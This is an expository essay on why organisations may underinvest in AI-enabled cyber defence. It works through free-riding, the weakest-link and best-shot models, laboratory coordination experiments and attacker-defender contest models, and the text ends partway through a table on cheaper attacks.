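# Free-riding among cyber defenders when AI makes it cheap to attack many targets

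## The question and the terms it needs

In the economics of computer security, free-riding among cyber defenders means that an organisation spends less on protecting its systems because other organisations' spending already protects them. Suppose a water utility, a hospital and a bank all run the same remote-access software, and a flaw in it lets a stranger log in. An attacker who has learned to use the flaw against the utility can try the same method on the hospital and the bank at very little extra cost. Any one of the three could pay for an AI system to search the software and find the flaw before an attacker does. All three would then be safer, though two of them would have paid nothing. Each therefore has some reason to wait for the others, but if they all wait, the flaw remains.

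The utility, the hospital and the bank are defenders, meaning organisations that choose and pay for the protection of their own systems. AI defensive tools are AI systems that find flaws, write fixes, monitor networks or investigate alerts for a defender. The question is whether defenders left to themselves will spend too little on these tools.

A better-known question is whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Scholars discuss this as the offence-defence balance, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains as a comparison of what each side must invest to win. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) expected attackers to gain more in the short term, with a possible shift towards defenders later. Defenders could spend too little whichever side AI helps more. Even if a dollar of defence buys more than a dollar of attack,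 a defender may not spend it if most of the benefit would go to others.

### Flaws, exploits, patches and breaches

A flaw is a weakness that can cause harm when someone uses it or sets it off by accident. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this a vulnerability. An exploit is a tool, usually code, that uses the flaw to attack a system. In the example, the exploit is the script that logs the attacker in. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects the hospital only after the hospital installs it.

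A breach is a successful attack. USC's *Glossary Cybersecurity Terms from CISA* (2020) describes it as a compromise of security that leads to outcomes such as destruction, loss or alteration. Dykstra and Yurcik (2026) write in *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* that nobody knows how many data breaches occurred last year, because organisations define breaches differently and many go unnoticed or unreported. This makes it hard to measure directly whether defenders spend too little.

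The attack cost is what an attacker spends on each additional target. It excludes the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit, which the attacker pays once no matter how many organisations they attack.

### Public goods, club goods and spillovers

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep non-payers from using it. A public good is neither. When a researcher publishes a patch for the remote-access software, the bank's use of it leaves no less for the hospital, and nobody can easily stop the utility from using it too. A club good is excludable but not rival. An example is a feed of attack traces that requires a member login, which outsiders can't see but which works as well for fifty members as for one. A private good is both rival and excludable.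 A security analyst's time is a private good because an hour spent on the bank's alerts can't also be spent on the hospital's.

A good can move from one of these categories to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio, which was a public good until technology let broadcasters exclude listeners who had not paid. Information about attackers can also change category. Before it is released, whoever holds it can keep it or sell it to subscribers, so it is a club good at most. After release, it fits the classification in Rosenzweig's *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, which treats information about attackers as a public good because everyone can use it once it is available.

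A spillover, which economists usually call an externality, is a benefit or harm that a defender's choice causes others and that the defender does not consider when choosing. If the bank removes an intruder from its email system, the intruder can no longer use the bank's addresses to send the hospital false payment requests. The hospital benefits even though it had no part in the decision. Every public good produces spillovers like this, and so do many private goods.

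### Equilibrium, optimum and free-riding

Suppose an AI audit of the shared software costs 150 and is worth 100 to the hospital and 100 to the bank. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods, where two neighbours consider paying for a radio station. Each cell below gives the hospital's net gain, then the bank's.

| | Bank pays | Bank does not pay |
|---|---|---|
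| **Hospital pays** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Hospital does not pay** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If they split the bill, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. But whatever the bank does, the hospital does better by not paying. It gets 100 instead of 25 if the bank pays, and 0 instead of −50 if the bank does not. The bank faces the same figures, so neither pays. This outcome is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The social optimum is the set of choices that maximizes the total benefit to all defenders minus the total cost. Here it includes the audit, which costs 150 and yields 200. Underprovision means that defenders end up with less protection than they would have at the social optimum.

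Strictly speaking, nobody in this example free-rides, since nobody has supplied a good for others to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats this outcome, non-production, as one of two forms of the problem. In the other, some members of a group supply the good and the rest enjoy it.

A small change to the numbers produces the other form. Suppose the utility, the hospital and the bank can buy the audit in separate passes at 30 each. Later passes find fewer flaws, so each defender values the first pass at 40, the second at 20 and the third at 8. The bank buys one pass but not a second, which would bring it only 20. The hospital and the utility buy none, because the bank's pass already serves them. No one gains by changing course alone, so the equilibrium is one pass, which leaves the three together 90 better off (120 in benefits less 30 in cost). A second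 pass would bring the group another 60 in benefits for 30, raising the net benefit to 120. A third would add only 24 for another 30, so the optimum is two passes.

The hospital in this second case is free-riding. It spends less on protection because the bank's spending already protects it. If the bank stopped spending, the hospital would find the first pass worth buying for its own protection.

Cooperation is also harder in larger groups. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the project would fail if he didn't do his part, while a thousand people will hardly manage it. Three organisations in one town might easily meet and agree on the audit, but the software's thousands of other users have no similar opportunity.

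Coordination failure also keeps spending low, but it does so because one defender's extra effort is wasted unless the others match it. Rosenzweig calls this the assurance problem. Suppose the three networks are linked, so that an intruder in any of them can reach the rest. The hospital may then be willing to pay for better protection once it trusts the bank and the utility to do the same. It doesn't want them to pay in its place, because their spending is of little use without its own. Which problem arises depends partly on whether the group's security follows the sum of the members' efforts, the lowest effort (the weakest link) or the highest (the best shot). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) covers these three cases.

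### Who benefits from AI defensive tools

Whether defenders have a reason to hold back depends on what the tool does.

| What the AI tool does | Who benefits | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws in shared software | Every user of the software, once a patch exists and the user has installed it | Public, if the finder makes the result available to all |
| Writes patches for shared software | Every user who installs them | Public, or a club good if the vendor keeps patches for paying customers |
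| Watches a defender's own network and investigates its alerts | Mainly that defender, with some spillover to its partners | Private |
| Turns members' attack traces into a pooled feed | The members | Club |

The usual account of free-riding applies well to tools that search and repair shared code. It applies poorly to network monitoring, because the bank does little to detect intruders in the hospital's network by watching its own, so the hospital cannot leave the job to the bank. A pooled feed falls between the two. Its operator can exclude outsiders who don't pay for entry, but a member can still read everything and contribute few traces of its own.

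Private security spending can even be too high. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, considers an attacker who goes after whichever defender offers the highest expected gain. Protecting one target then sends the attacker to another, so each defender is spending in part to avoid being the next target. Bono concludes that defenders overspend on their private defences and underspend on pooling signals across organisations. *An Economic Analysis of the Private and Social Costs* contrasts locks and safes with security information in much the same way. Bono's formal model has a single defender, and he acknowledges that he argues for the result with many defenders without deriving it. Still, the point is enough to rule out any simple inference from total security budgets, because a sector could spend heavily and have too little of the protection that its members share.

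The philosopher Taddeo divides the field differently. She considers robust systems, which keep working despite bad inputs and errors, to be a club good currently because access depends on price, and she thinks societies should treat them as a public good. She does not extend this to monitoring, which threatens privacy, or to active responses against attackers, which may escalate conflict. Her view concerns what governments should secure for everyone, so it does not address what defenders will buy when governments do nothing.

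### The argument for underprovision

The case for expecting too little AI-enabled defence has five premises:

1. AI lowers the attack cost.
2. A breach at one defender harms others.
3. Each defender counts only its own losses and costs.
4. Part of the benefit of AI defensive tools goes to those who do not pay for them.
5. No vendor, association or government fills the gap.

The conclusion is that defenders left to themselves will buy too little AI-enabled defence, both shared and private, and that AI makes the shortfall more serious. It depends on all five premises, and dropping any one leaves a narrower claim or none.

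Bono argues that finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through a victim's network used to depend on scarce skill but now get cheaper with scale, as computing does. Guo and colleagues add that an attacker loses little by failing, since an attempt that fails on one system may work on the next. By themselves, lower attack costs give every defender a reason to buy more protection. They raise the stakes in the argument because organisations that were once not worth an attacker's time become worth a try. If attacks had not become cheaper, there might still be a shortfall in protection, but it would be an old problem that AI had not made worse.

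The harm a breach does to others matters most for tools that a defender uses on its own network, such as monitoring. A breach at the utility can leave the hospital without water, and a breach at the bank can delay wages at both. If breaches hurt only their victims, each defender would have reason to buy about the right amount of monitoring, and any underspending would be on shared tools.

Economists usually assume that defenders count only their own losses, and Dykstra and Yurcik rely on this assumption when they write that firms invest up to the point where private benefit equals private cost. It probably fits the bank better than it fits a public hospital, whose managers may care about the town's water for its own sake. The law can also make defenders count other people's losses by making them pay for harm they let through. Rosenzweig wrote in about 2011 that no mechanism held software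 makers or internet providers responsible for the costs of their security failures, which users had to bear.

Benefits to non-payers don't by themselves show that protection is underprovided. Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, points out that a spillover matters only if it remains at the margin, meaning that the next unit of protection would also help others enough to be worth its cost. If the second pass of the audit had been worth 8 to each defender instead of 20, it would have brought the group 24 at a cost of 30, so one pass would have been the optimum. The hospital and the utility would still have been free-riding on the bank, but nothing would have been underprovided.

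Dourado mainly questions the gap and who might fill it. Economists long cited the lighthouse as a service that no private owner could charge for, until Ronald Coase found from the records that private builders had put up most of Britain's seventeenth-century lighthouses. A harbour that collected fees from ships had good reason to build a light that brought more of them in. A software vendor may be in a similar position. It sells to the utility, the hospital and the bank, so it could pay 150 for the audit and recover 50 from each through its price. Software that volunteers give away has no seller to do this, and a vendor may not be able to raise its price if its customers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones.

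Some evidence supports the sceptics. Powell's *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, a study of financial services, took the industry's large and growing security spending as a sign that firms were not, in general, free-riding. This is evidence against the idea that banks neglect security altogether. It is weaker evidence about shared tools, since a bank that spends a great deal on its own network may spend nothing on the code it shares with others, and weaker still about water utilities.

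### Weak defence for other reasons

A defender may be badly protected without any free-riding. If monitoring is worth 100 to the water utility and costs 60, but the utility has only 20 to spend, it will go without monitoring regardless of what the bank or the hospital does. Guo and colleagues expected defenders short of money and expertise to gain little from AI at first, because testing and installing fixes would still take much labour. Dourado suspected that when owners of critical infrastructure spend too little, it is more often because they do not know which further precautions are worth the cost. He noted that people who spoke of market failure could rarely name a worthwhile precaution that firms were neglecting.

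These cases look alike from outside because any of them could produce a low security budget. They differ in what would make the defender spend more. A free-rider spends more if the others stop spending, and a defender held back by coordination failure spends more once it can rely on the others to spend too. The utility that has only 20 would spend more if it had more money. A utility that does not know which tools work needs someone to show it, and might spend a grant on the wrong ones.

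## Three ways separate efforts combine into group security

Whether a defender can leave the work to others depends on how the group's efforts combine. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) gives a computing example for each of the three rules. Under the total-effort rule, protection depends on the sum of everyone's effort. For example, an attacker who wants a building plan whose parts are spread across many of a company's machines may have to compromise most of them one by one. Under the weakest-link rule, the least-protected point sets the security of the whole network, as when one weak password may let an intruder past the outer defences and on to everything inside. Under the best-shot rule, only the best-protected machine counts, so a document that someone wants to censor stays public as long as one server holding it survives.

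Defenders' efforts with the same AI tool can combine in different ways. If several defenders run AI audits of their shared remote-access software, and each audit finds flaws that the others miss, their efforts add up. If the most thorough audit finds everything the others would find, only that one matters. Monitoring comes closer to the weakest-link case when the defenders' networks are connected.

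### The model

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the three rules in 1983, and *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies them to computer systems. Each defender chooses an effort x, which costs c per unit. F is the sum, the lowest or the highest of the efforts, depending on the rule. P(F) is the probability that the system holds, which rises with F but by less and less. A defender to whom a working system is worth v receives

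P(F)v − cx

and the group's payoff is the sum of these amounts. The attacker has no choices to make in this version and does not react to what the defenders do.

A defender whose own effort sets F keeps adding effort until the benefit of one more small unit equals its cost. This happens when vP′(F) = c, where P′ is the gain in probability per extra unit of F. The defender's effort therefore depends only on the ratio of benefit to cost, v/c.

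As an example, let P(F) = 1 − exp(−F). The probability of failure is then exp(−F), and each further unit of F removes 63% of the remaining risk. The condition above becomes F = ln(v/c). Suppose a school and a print shop join the utility, the hospital and the bank, and all five have v = 10 and c = 1. With no help from the others, each would choose ln 10 = 2.30 units of effort and accept a 10% chance of failure.

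### Total effort

Suppose the bank supplies 2.30 units. That is already the total the hospital wants, so the hospital adds nothing, and neither do the other three defenders. With identical defenders, any division of the 2.30 is an equilibrium. The bank may supply all of it, or each of the five may supply 0.46. The system fails 10% of the time either way.

The optimum is based on the benefit to all five, so it satisfies 50P′(F) = 1. This gives F = ln 50 ≈ 3.91 and a failure rate of 2%. The group's net gain would be 45.09 instead of 42.70.

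A slight difference in stakes determines who supplies the protection. If the system is worth 12 to the bank, the bank wants ln 12 = 2.48 units in total. When the others supply 2.30, the bank adds 0.18. The others now have more protection than they would pay for, so they cut back, and the bank fills the gap each time until it supplies all 2.48 units. *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the general result that the defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the protection and the rest free-ride.

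The defender with the highest ratio of v to c may not be the one with the lowest cost. Suppose a hospital has v = 10 and c = 1, and a bank has v = 30 and c = 2. The bank's ratio is 15 and the hospital's is 10, so the bank supplies 2.71 units at a cost of 5.42. The hospital could have supplied the same amount for 2.71. At the optimum, the hospital would supply all 3.69 units because its cost per unit is lower.

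Such an extreme split depends on the assumption that every unit of effort costs the same. If each further unit instead costs more than the last, with a total cost of x²/2 for x units, each of the original five defenders would supply 1.75 units alone but supplies 0.57 in the group. All of them free-ride, doing about a third of what they would do alone, but none stops altogether. This is probably closer to how organisations behave, because a security team gives up less for its first hours on shared code than for later hours that displace its other work.

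The gap between equilibrium and optimum widens as the group grows. With fifty identical defenders and constant costs, the equilibrium is still 2.30 units, while the optimum rises to 6.21 units, which gives a failure rate of 0.2%. When costs differ, however, a large group has an advantage because it is more likely to include someone who can do the work at low cost. If a newcomer to the group of five could supply effort at 0.5 per unit, it would supply 3.00 units out of self-interest alone and cut the failure rate to 5%.

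### Best shot

Under the best-shot rule, a second, smaller effort adds nothing, so only one defender contributes. If the bank supplies 2.30 units, the hospital can improve group security only by supplying more than 2.30 units itself. As under total effort, the optimum is for a single defender to supply 3.91 units.

Under best shot, the defender with the highest ratio does not always supply the effort. *System Reliability and Free Riding* concludes that it does, treating best shot as equivalent to total effort. Suppose the system is worth 12 to the bank and 10 to the hospital, and the hospital already supplies 2.30 units. The bank gets 10.80 by doing nothing. To raise the effort to 2.48 units, it would have to supply all of them itself, rather than adding 0.18 as it would under total effort, and this would leave it with 8.52. The hospital therefore keeps supplying the effort, although the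 bank has more at stake. The paper's conclusion does hold when the stakes differ a great deal. If the system were worth only 2 to the hospital, the hospital would supply 0.69 units and leave a 50% chance of failure. Even if the system were worth only 10 to the bank, the bank would then rather do the work itself and get 6.70 than do nothing and get 5.

When the members of a best-shot group have similar stakes, several of them could pay, and there is no obvious way to choose which one should. If the five defenders decide at the same time, two may pay for the same audit, or each may wait for another to do it.

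### Weakest link

Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by exceeding the lowest effort among the others. If the other four each supply 1 unit, the bank also supplies 1, because a second unit would cost it 1 and add no protection, while dropping to zero would save it 1 but lose it 6.32. The bank would match the others up to 2.30 units, the most it would ever choose. Any effort level from 0 to 2.30 is therefore an equilibrium if all five supply it, including zero, where nobody protects anything.

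Security also takes more effort here, since all five defenders must add a unit to raise the lowest effort by one unit. The optimum satisfies 50P′(F) = 5, which again gives 2.30. The best equilibrium is therefore the optimum for any number of identical defenders, because total benefit and total effort both grow in proportion to the number of defenders.

The group may not reach that equilibrium. If all five defenders remain at zero, each loses the 6.70 it could have had, and the group loses 33.49. Under total effort, the same group lost only 2.39 to free-riding. Even in a very large total-effort group, the average loss would be less than 1 per defender, because the equilibrium already gives each defender 9 of a possible 10 in benefits. The comparison depends on the numbers chosen, but it is a reason not to assume that free-riding is the worst outcome for a group's security.

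Unequal stakes leave the group with too little security even when its members coordinate. Suppose the system is worth only 2 to the print shop. The shop will supply at most ln 2 = 0.69 units of effort, so the other four stop there too, and the system fails half the time. The system is worth 42 to the five together, and it costs 5 for each of them to add one unit, so the optimum is ln 8.4 = 2.13 units each, with a failure rate of 12%. If the print shop has the usual stake of 10 but pays 5 per unit, it also stops at 0.69 units. The optimum is then lower, at 1.71 units, because the print shop's effort uses more resources.

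| Five defenders | Equilibrium effort (failure rate) | Optimal effort (failure rate) | Net gain the group loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort or best shot, all alike | 2.30 (10%) | 3.91 (2%) | 2.39 |
| Weakest link, all alike, best equilibrium | 2.30 (10%) | 2.30 (10%) | 0 |
| Weakest link, all alike, worst equilibrium | 0 (100%) | 2.30 (10%) | 33.49 |
| Weakest link, one defender with v = 2, best equilibrium | 0.69 (50%) | 2.13 (12%) | 8.82 |
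| Weakest link, one defender with c = 5, best equilibrium | 0.69 (50%) | 1.71 (18%) | 6.80 |

*Under total effort and best shot the efforts are group totals or the single payer's effort; under weakest link they are efforts per defender.*

The print shop holds back because it counts only its own stake of 2 and ignores the 40 that the others have at risk, which makes this a spillover. It is not free-riding, because the print shop would also stop protecting itself if the others stopped. It is not a coordination failure either, because no promise from the others would persuade the print shop to raise its effort above 0.69. In a weakest-link group, underprovision therefore comes from coordination failure or unequal stakes, and free-riding in the strict sense occurs only under the other two rules.

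Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in his earlier paper, shows that unequal stakes create a conflict. One party can gain only at the other's expense when the level of effort is between the most that the less willing party would supply and the most that the other would. In the example, this range runs from 0.69 to 2.30. Moving to the optimum of 2.13 would make each of the four larger defenders 2.37 better off and the print shop 0.67 worse off. The four could each pay the print shop about 0.17 to cover its loss and still be much better off, provided that they could check that it did the work. A legal standard of care could have a similar effect.

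Many groups lie between total effort and weakest link. Hirshleifer represents them by ranking the efforts from lowest to highest and giving each a weight, with the heaviest weight on the lowest. Equal weights give total effort, and putting all the weight on the lowest effort gives weakest link. Between these extremes, a strong defender can partly make up for a weak one, so some free-riding becomes possible again.

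Backups make a weakest-link group more fragile. In a model by Grossklags and colleagues, each defender can buy self-insurance, such as good backups, which reduces its own loss whatever the others do. Protection ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the expected loss from attacks is 10, full protection costs 1 and full backup costs 4. If the lowest protection in the group is below two thirds, every defender does best to give up protection entirely and rely on backups. Each then pays 4, whereas full protection by everyone would have cost each of them 1. A group that starts out half protected can therefore end up with no protection.

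### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these predictions by paying people according to the three rules. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tried to explain why people free-ride far less than the standard theory predicts. They suspected that the combining rule was part of the reason, since free-riding should be lowest under weakest link and highest under best shot. Their results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules when one player moved after seeing the other's choice.

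*Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on how economic theory fares in experiments, describes the best-shot version. Two players each chose a contribution, and both received the benefit set by the larger one.

| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | Net gain to a sole contributor |
|---|---|---|
| $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 |
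| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 |

A player who expects nothing from the other does best by contributing $3.28. The first mover can foresee this, contribute nothing and collect $3.70, leaving the second mover with $0.42. Players in the experiment behaved roughly this way. A contribution of $6.50 would have given the pair a joint net gain of $6.70 instead of $4.12, so the experiment produced underprovision as well as free-riding.

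Prasnikar and Roth ran a variation in 1992 in which players kept the same role for all ten rounds. When players knew that both faced the same payoffs, the first mover never paid in the last eight rounds. When they knew only their own payoffs, one player still usually paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but in more than half of those matches the first mover was the one who paid. Experience didn't necessarily correct this, because a first mover who pays never finds out that the other player would have paid instead. A defender who knows little about what a shared flaw would cost others may likewise keep paying for audits that somebody else would have bought.

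*System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that if one defender in a weakest-link group visibly commits before the other, only the best equilibrium survives, because the first mover knows that the other will match it. Under total effort, however, visibly committing first leaves security unchanged or makes it worse. For example, if the bank (v = 12) can commit to doing nothing, the hospital (v = 10) supplies 2.30 units instead of the 2.48 the bank would have supplied, and the failure rate rises from 8.3% to 10%.

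Hirshleifer expected weakest-link groups to do well, since nobody can free-ride, and Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt report that two-player experiments confirmed this. Larger groups did much worse in experiments that Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published in 1990. Crawford (1991) describes the design in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Between 14 and 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. A player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Each player therefore earned $1.30 a round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10. After each round the players learned the lowest effort.

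| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Large group | 72% chose the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Same group, effort free of charge | 96% chose the highest effort by the fifth round |
| Same group, effort costly again | 84% chose the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs, costly effort | 90% chose the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round, costly effort | No clear trend |

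The players evidently understood the game, since nearly all of them chose the highest effort when it cost nothing. But the groups returned to the lowest effort once effort had a cost again. Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what the other players would do.

That uncertainty matters more in a large group. Consider a player choosing between 7 and 1 who expects each of the others to choose one of those two numbers as well. Choosing 7 earns more on average only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. In a pair, the other player need only be more likely than not to choose 7. In a group of 16, each of the other 15 must choose it with a probability above 95%, assuming that they decide independently. In theory, group size makes no difference to identical defenders in a weakest-link group, but that result applies to the best equilibrium and does not establish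 whether the defenders will reach it.

By the same calculation, each of the five defenders must be at least 71% confident in each of the others to choose 2.30 units of effort over none. With fifty defenders, the required confidence is 97%. Cheaper effort lowers it. If AI tools cut the cost per unit from 1 to 0.2, and the five defenders chose between nothing and their new maximum of 3.91 units, the required confidence would fall to 53%.

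When pay depended on the group's median effort, with a penalty for straying from it, nearly all groups of nine settled at the median they started with instead of collapsing to the lowest effort. A system that can tolerate a few careless members may therefore avoid collapse, but it can still get stuck at a mediocre level of effort.

Researchers disagree about how common such failures are. In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann reviewed the later experiments and concluded that coordination failure is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Unlike the students, defenders in the same town can talk to one another. But the students learned the lowest effort after every round, whereas a hospital may never find out how well the bank protects its network.

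*Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, a small pilot study by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, came closer to those conditions. Students set levels of protection and self-insurance against random attacks, which occurred about once every three rounds. They did not know the size of their group, what the others chose or that the weakest link decided the outcome. None of the three groups settled into a predicted equilibrium in 150 rounds. Three groups are too few to show what defenders generally do, but the result suggests that defenders will also struggle to coordinate on the best equilibrium if they don't know which rule links their efforts.

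## Contests in which the attacker needs only one breach

The attacker in the models above does not react to what the defenders do. Real attackers choose where to attack and how hard to try, and they often succeed if any one defense fails. Economists study this as a contest, in which both sides put in effort to win something and neither gets its effort back.

The outcome depends on the contest success function, the formula that turns the two sides' efforts into each side's chance of winning. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) compares two such functions. Under the lottery function, a defender who puts in d units of effort against an attacker's a units holds with probability d/(a + d). If a bank puts 3 units into protecting a server and the attacker puts in 1, the bank holds the server 75% of the time. Under the auction function, the side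 that puts in more effort always wins. The lottery function suits attacks in which luck plays a large part, such as a phishing email that an employee may or may not open. The auction function probably fits better when an exploit's success depends on which side did the better work.

### One defender with many points to guard

Suppose the bank runs n internet-facing servers, and an intruder who gets into any one of them gets everything. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed this kind of contest using the lottery function for each server. Keeping every server safe is worth v_D to the bank, and breaking into at least one is worth v_A to the attacker. Both sides simultaneously choose how much effort to put into each server, and each unit of effort costs 1.

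Kovenock and colleagues later proved that this contest has only one equilibrium, which takes one of two forms:

- If v_D is at least (n − 1)v_A, the bank protects all its servers equally. Each server holds with probability v_D/(v_A + v_D), and the chance that they all hold is this number raised to the power n.
- If v_D is less than (n − 1)v_A, the bank protects all its servers equally with probability v_D/[(n − 1)v_A]. The rest of the time it protects none of them.

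The attacker targets every server equally hard in both cases. The table applies these formulas to a bank with 100 at stake and an attacker who would gain 20.

| Servers | Chance that the bank defends at all | Chance that every server holds | Bank's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 83% | 69.4 |
| 2 | 100% | 69% | 46.3 |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 6.7 |
| 6 | 100% | 33% | 0 |
| 11 | 50% | 18% | 0 |
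| 21 | 25% | 9% | 0 |

Each extra server adds to the bank's costs and gives the attacker another chance to break in. From six servers on, the bank expects to gain nothing from the contest, so it does equally well by defending everything or by giving up. It can't give up every time, though, because an attacker who knew this would put in almost no effort, and even light protection would then be worthwhile. Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage at each of them.

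The bank gives up because protection costs as much as it is worth. It is not free-riding or waiting for others to match its effort, since nobody else protects its servers. The bank would do better with cheaper protection or fewer servers. Cutting the number of servers from six to two would raise its chance of avoiding a breach from 33% to 69%, even if the attacker's skill and motives stayed the same.

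Giving up also depends on the assumption that the two sides move at the same time. In Deurlington's model (2024, *Essays in Security Economics*), the attacker sees the defender's protection before acting. The defender then always puts in some effort, and sometimes enough to deter any attack. For example, the bank with two servers could visibly put 20 units into each. An attacker who stands to gain 20 would lose by attacking, however it divided its effort. The bank would spend 40 and keep its 100, a net gain of 60 instead of 46.3.

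### Fixed budgets

In Clark and Konrad's model, both sides can spend as much as they think the prize is worth. A security team more often has a fixed budget for the year and gains nothing by leaving part of it unspent. In Colonel Blotto games, two players divide fixed budgets of this kind among several points, and whoever commits more to a point wins it. The mathematician Émile Borel described the first such game in 1921. The name comes from Gross and Wagner's 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force.

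In the ordinary version, each player tries to win as many points as possible. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, present a version in which the defender must hold all n points and the attacker needs only one. If the defender's budget is X and the attacker's is Y, the defender's chance of holding is

1 − nY/(2X) if X is at least nY, and

X/(2nY) if X is less than nY.

With X = 10 and Y = 1, the bank keeps the attacker out of all its servers 75% of the time if it has 5 servers, 50% if it has 10 and 25% if it has 20.

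The formula follows from how both sides keep their choices unpredictable. If a bank always put 2 units into each of its 5 servers, an attacker could save up and occasionally strike with slightly more. The bank therefore draws a random amount between 0 and 4 and puts that amount into every server, which uses 10 units on average. An attacker who puts 1 unit into attacking one server breaches that server a quarter of the time. Splitting the unit among several servers would be worse, because all the servers have the same protection and only the strongest attack matters.

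With 20 servers, the bank doesn't have the budget to do this. One way to reach the 25% is to protect nothing half the time and put a random amount between 0 and 2 into every server the other half. So the bank sometimes gives up here too, even though it has a fixed budget that it can't save for other purposes.

Doubling the attacker's budget has the same effect as doubling the number of points. The bank with 5 servers goes from 75% to 50% whether the attacker's budget rises to 2 or the bank adds another 5 servers. If AI tools halve the price of attack effort, an attacker with the same money has twice the effective budget, and the bank must double its own to get back to 75%. In Paarporn and Marden's model, each side can sometimes exceed its budget if it stays within it on average. That assumption probably fits a team that can shift spending between months better than one with a fixed number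 of staff.

### Many defenders and one breach

A single owner of all the points takes the whole loss from a breach into account, so free-riding can arise only when several defenders each pay to protect their own part. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) models a contest between a group of defenders, to whom the weakest-link rule applies, and a group of attackers, to whom the best-shot rule applies.

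In the basic model, holding is worth v₂ to every defender and a breach is worth v₁ to every attacker. Everyone chooses at the same time and knows what the prize is worth to everyone else. If X₂ is the lowest effort among the defenders and X₁ the highest among the attackers, the defenders hold with probability X₂/(X₁ + X₂). A defender who puts in x therefore receives

v₂X₂/(X₁ + X₂) − x

and attackers' payoffs have the same form.

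In these contests, all the defenders win or lose together. This describes the utility, the hospital and the bank only if an intruder in any one of their networks can reach the other two. If their networks are separate, a breach at the hospital would leave the bank's systems untouched.

Chowdhury and Topolyan build up the equilibrium from three lemmas:

1. Both groups put in some effort. If the defenders put in none, the tiniest attack would be certain to succeed, and each attacker would want to make its attack tinier still. If the attackers put in none, the defenders would likewise keep cutting back. Neither situation can be an equilibrium.
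2. Only one attacker puts in effort, as in any best-shot group.
3. All the defenders put in the same effort, as in any weakest-link group.

The contest therefore comes down to one attacker's effort, x₁, against the defenders' common effort, x₂. The attacker adds effort until one more unit brings it no more than the unit costs, which happens when v₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1. A defender who cuts back weakens the whole group, so it keeps up its effort as long as v₂x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² is at least 1. Together these conditions allow any common effort above zero and up to

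v₁v₂²/(v₁ + v₂)².

Free-riding therefore occurs among the attackers and not among the defenders, though the defenders can still fail to coordinate. If v₁ and v₂ are both 100, any common effort up to 25 units is an equilibrium, because no defender can do better by changing its effort alone. At 25 units the defenders hold half the time, and each has an expected net gain of 25. At 4 units they hold 20% of the time and gain 16 each, and at 1 unit they hold 10% of the time and gain 9 each. Chowdhury and Topolyan show that only the highest of these equilibria survives if members of a group can agree on a joint change that makes some of them better off and none worse off. The calculations below use their model and assume that the defenders coordinate in this way.

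Free-riding among attackers can help the defenders. Suppose a breach is worth 100 to one attacker and 60 to another, and preventing a breach is worth 100 to each defender. In one equilibrium, only the attacker with more at stake makes an effort, and the defenders prevent a breach half the time. In another, only the attacker with less at stake does. It tries less hard, so the defenders succeed 62.5% of the time. This requires the attackers to share the prize, as allied intelligence agencies might share stolen files. Criminal gangs competing for the same ransom have no reason to leave the attack to one another.

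Free-riding among defenders returns if their efforts are added together. Suppose holding is worth 160 to the bank, 100 to the hospital and 40 to the utility, and v₁ is 100. Under Chowdhury and Topolyan's result for this case, the bank supplies all the protection, as it would if the attacker did not react. It puts in 37.9 units, and the group holds 62% of the time. If the three chose jointly, they would put in 56.3 units and hold 75% of the time.

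### What happens when attacks get cheaper

The model has no separate term for the cost of attack effort, but a fall in that cost has the same effect as a rise in v₁. An attacker who gains 100 from a breach and pays 0.25 per unit of effort makes the same choices as one who gains 400 and pays 1. Kovenock and colleagues note the same equivalence in their model.

With v₂ = 100 for every defender, the highest equilibrium changes as follows.

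| v₁ | Each defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Chance of holding | Each defender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.2 | 11.1 | 67% | 44.4 |
| 100 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 |
| 400 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 20% | 4.0 |

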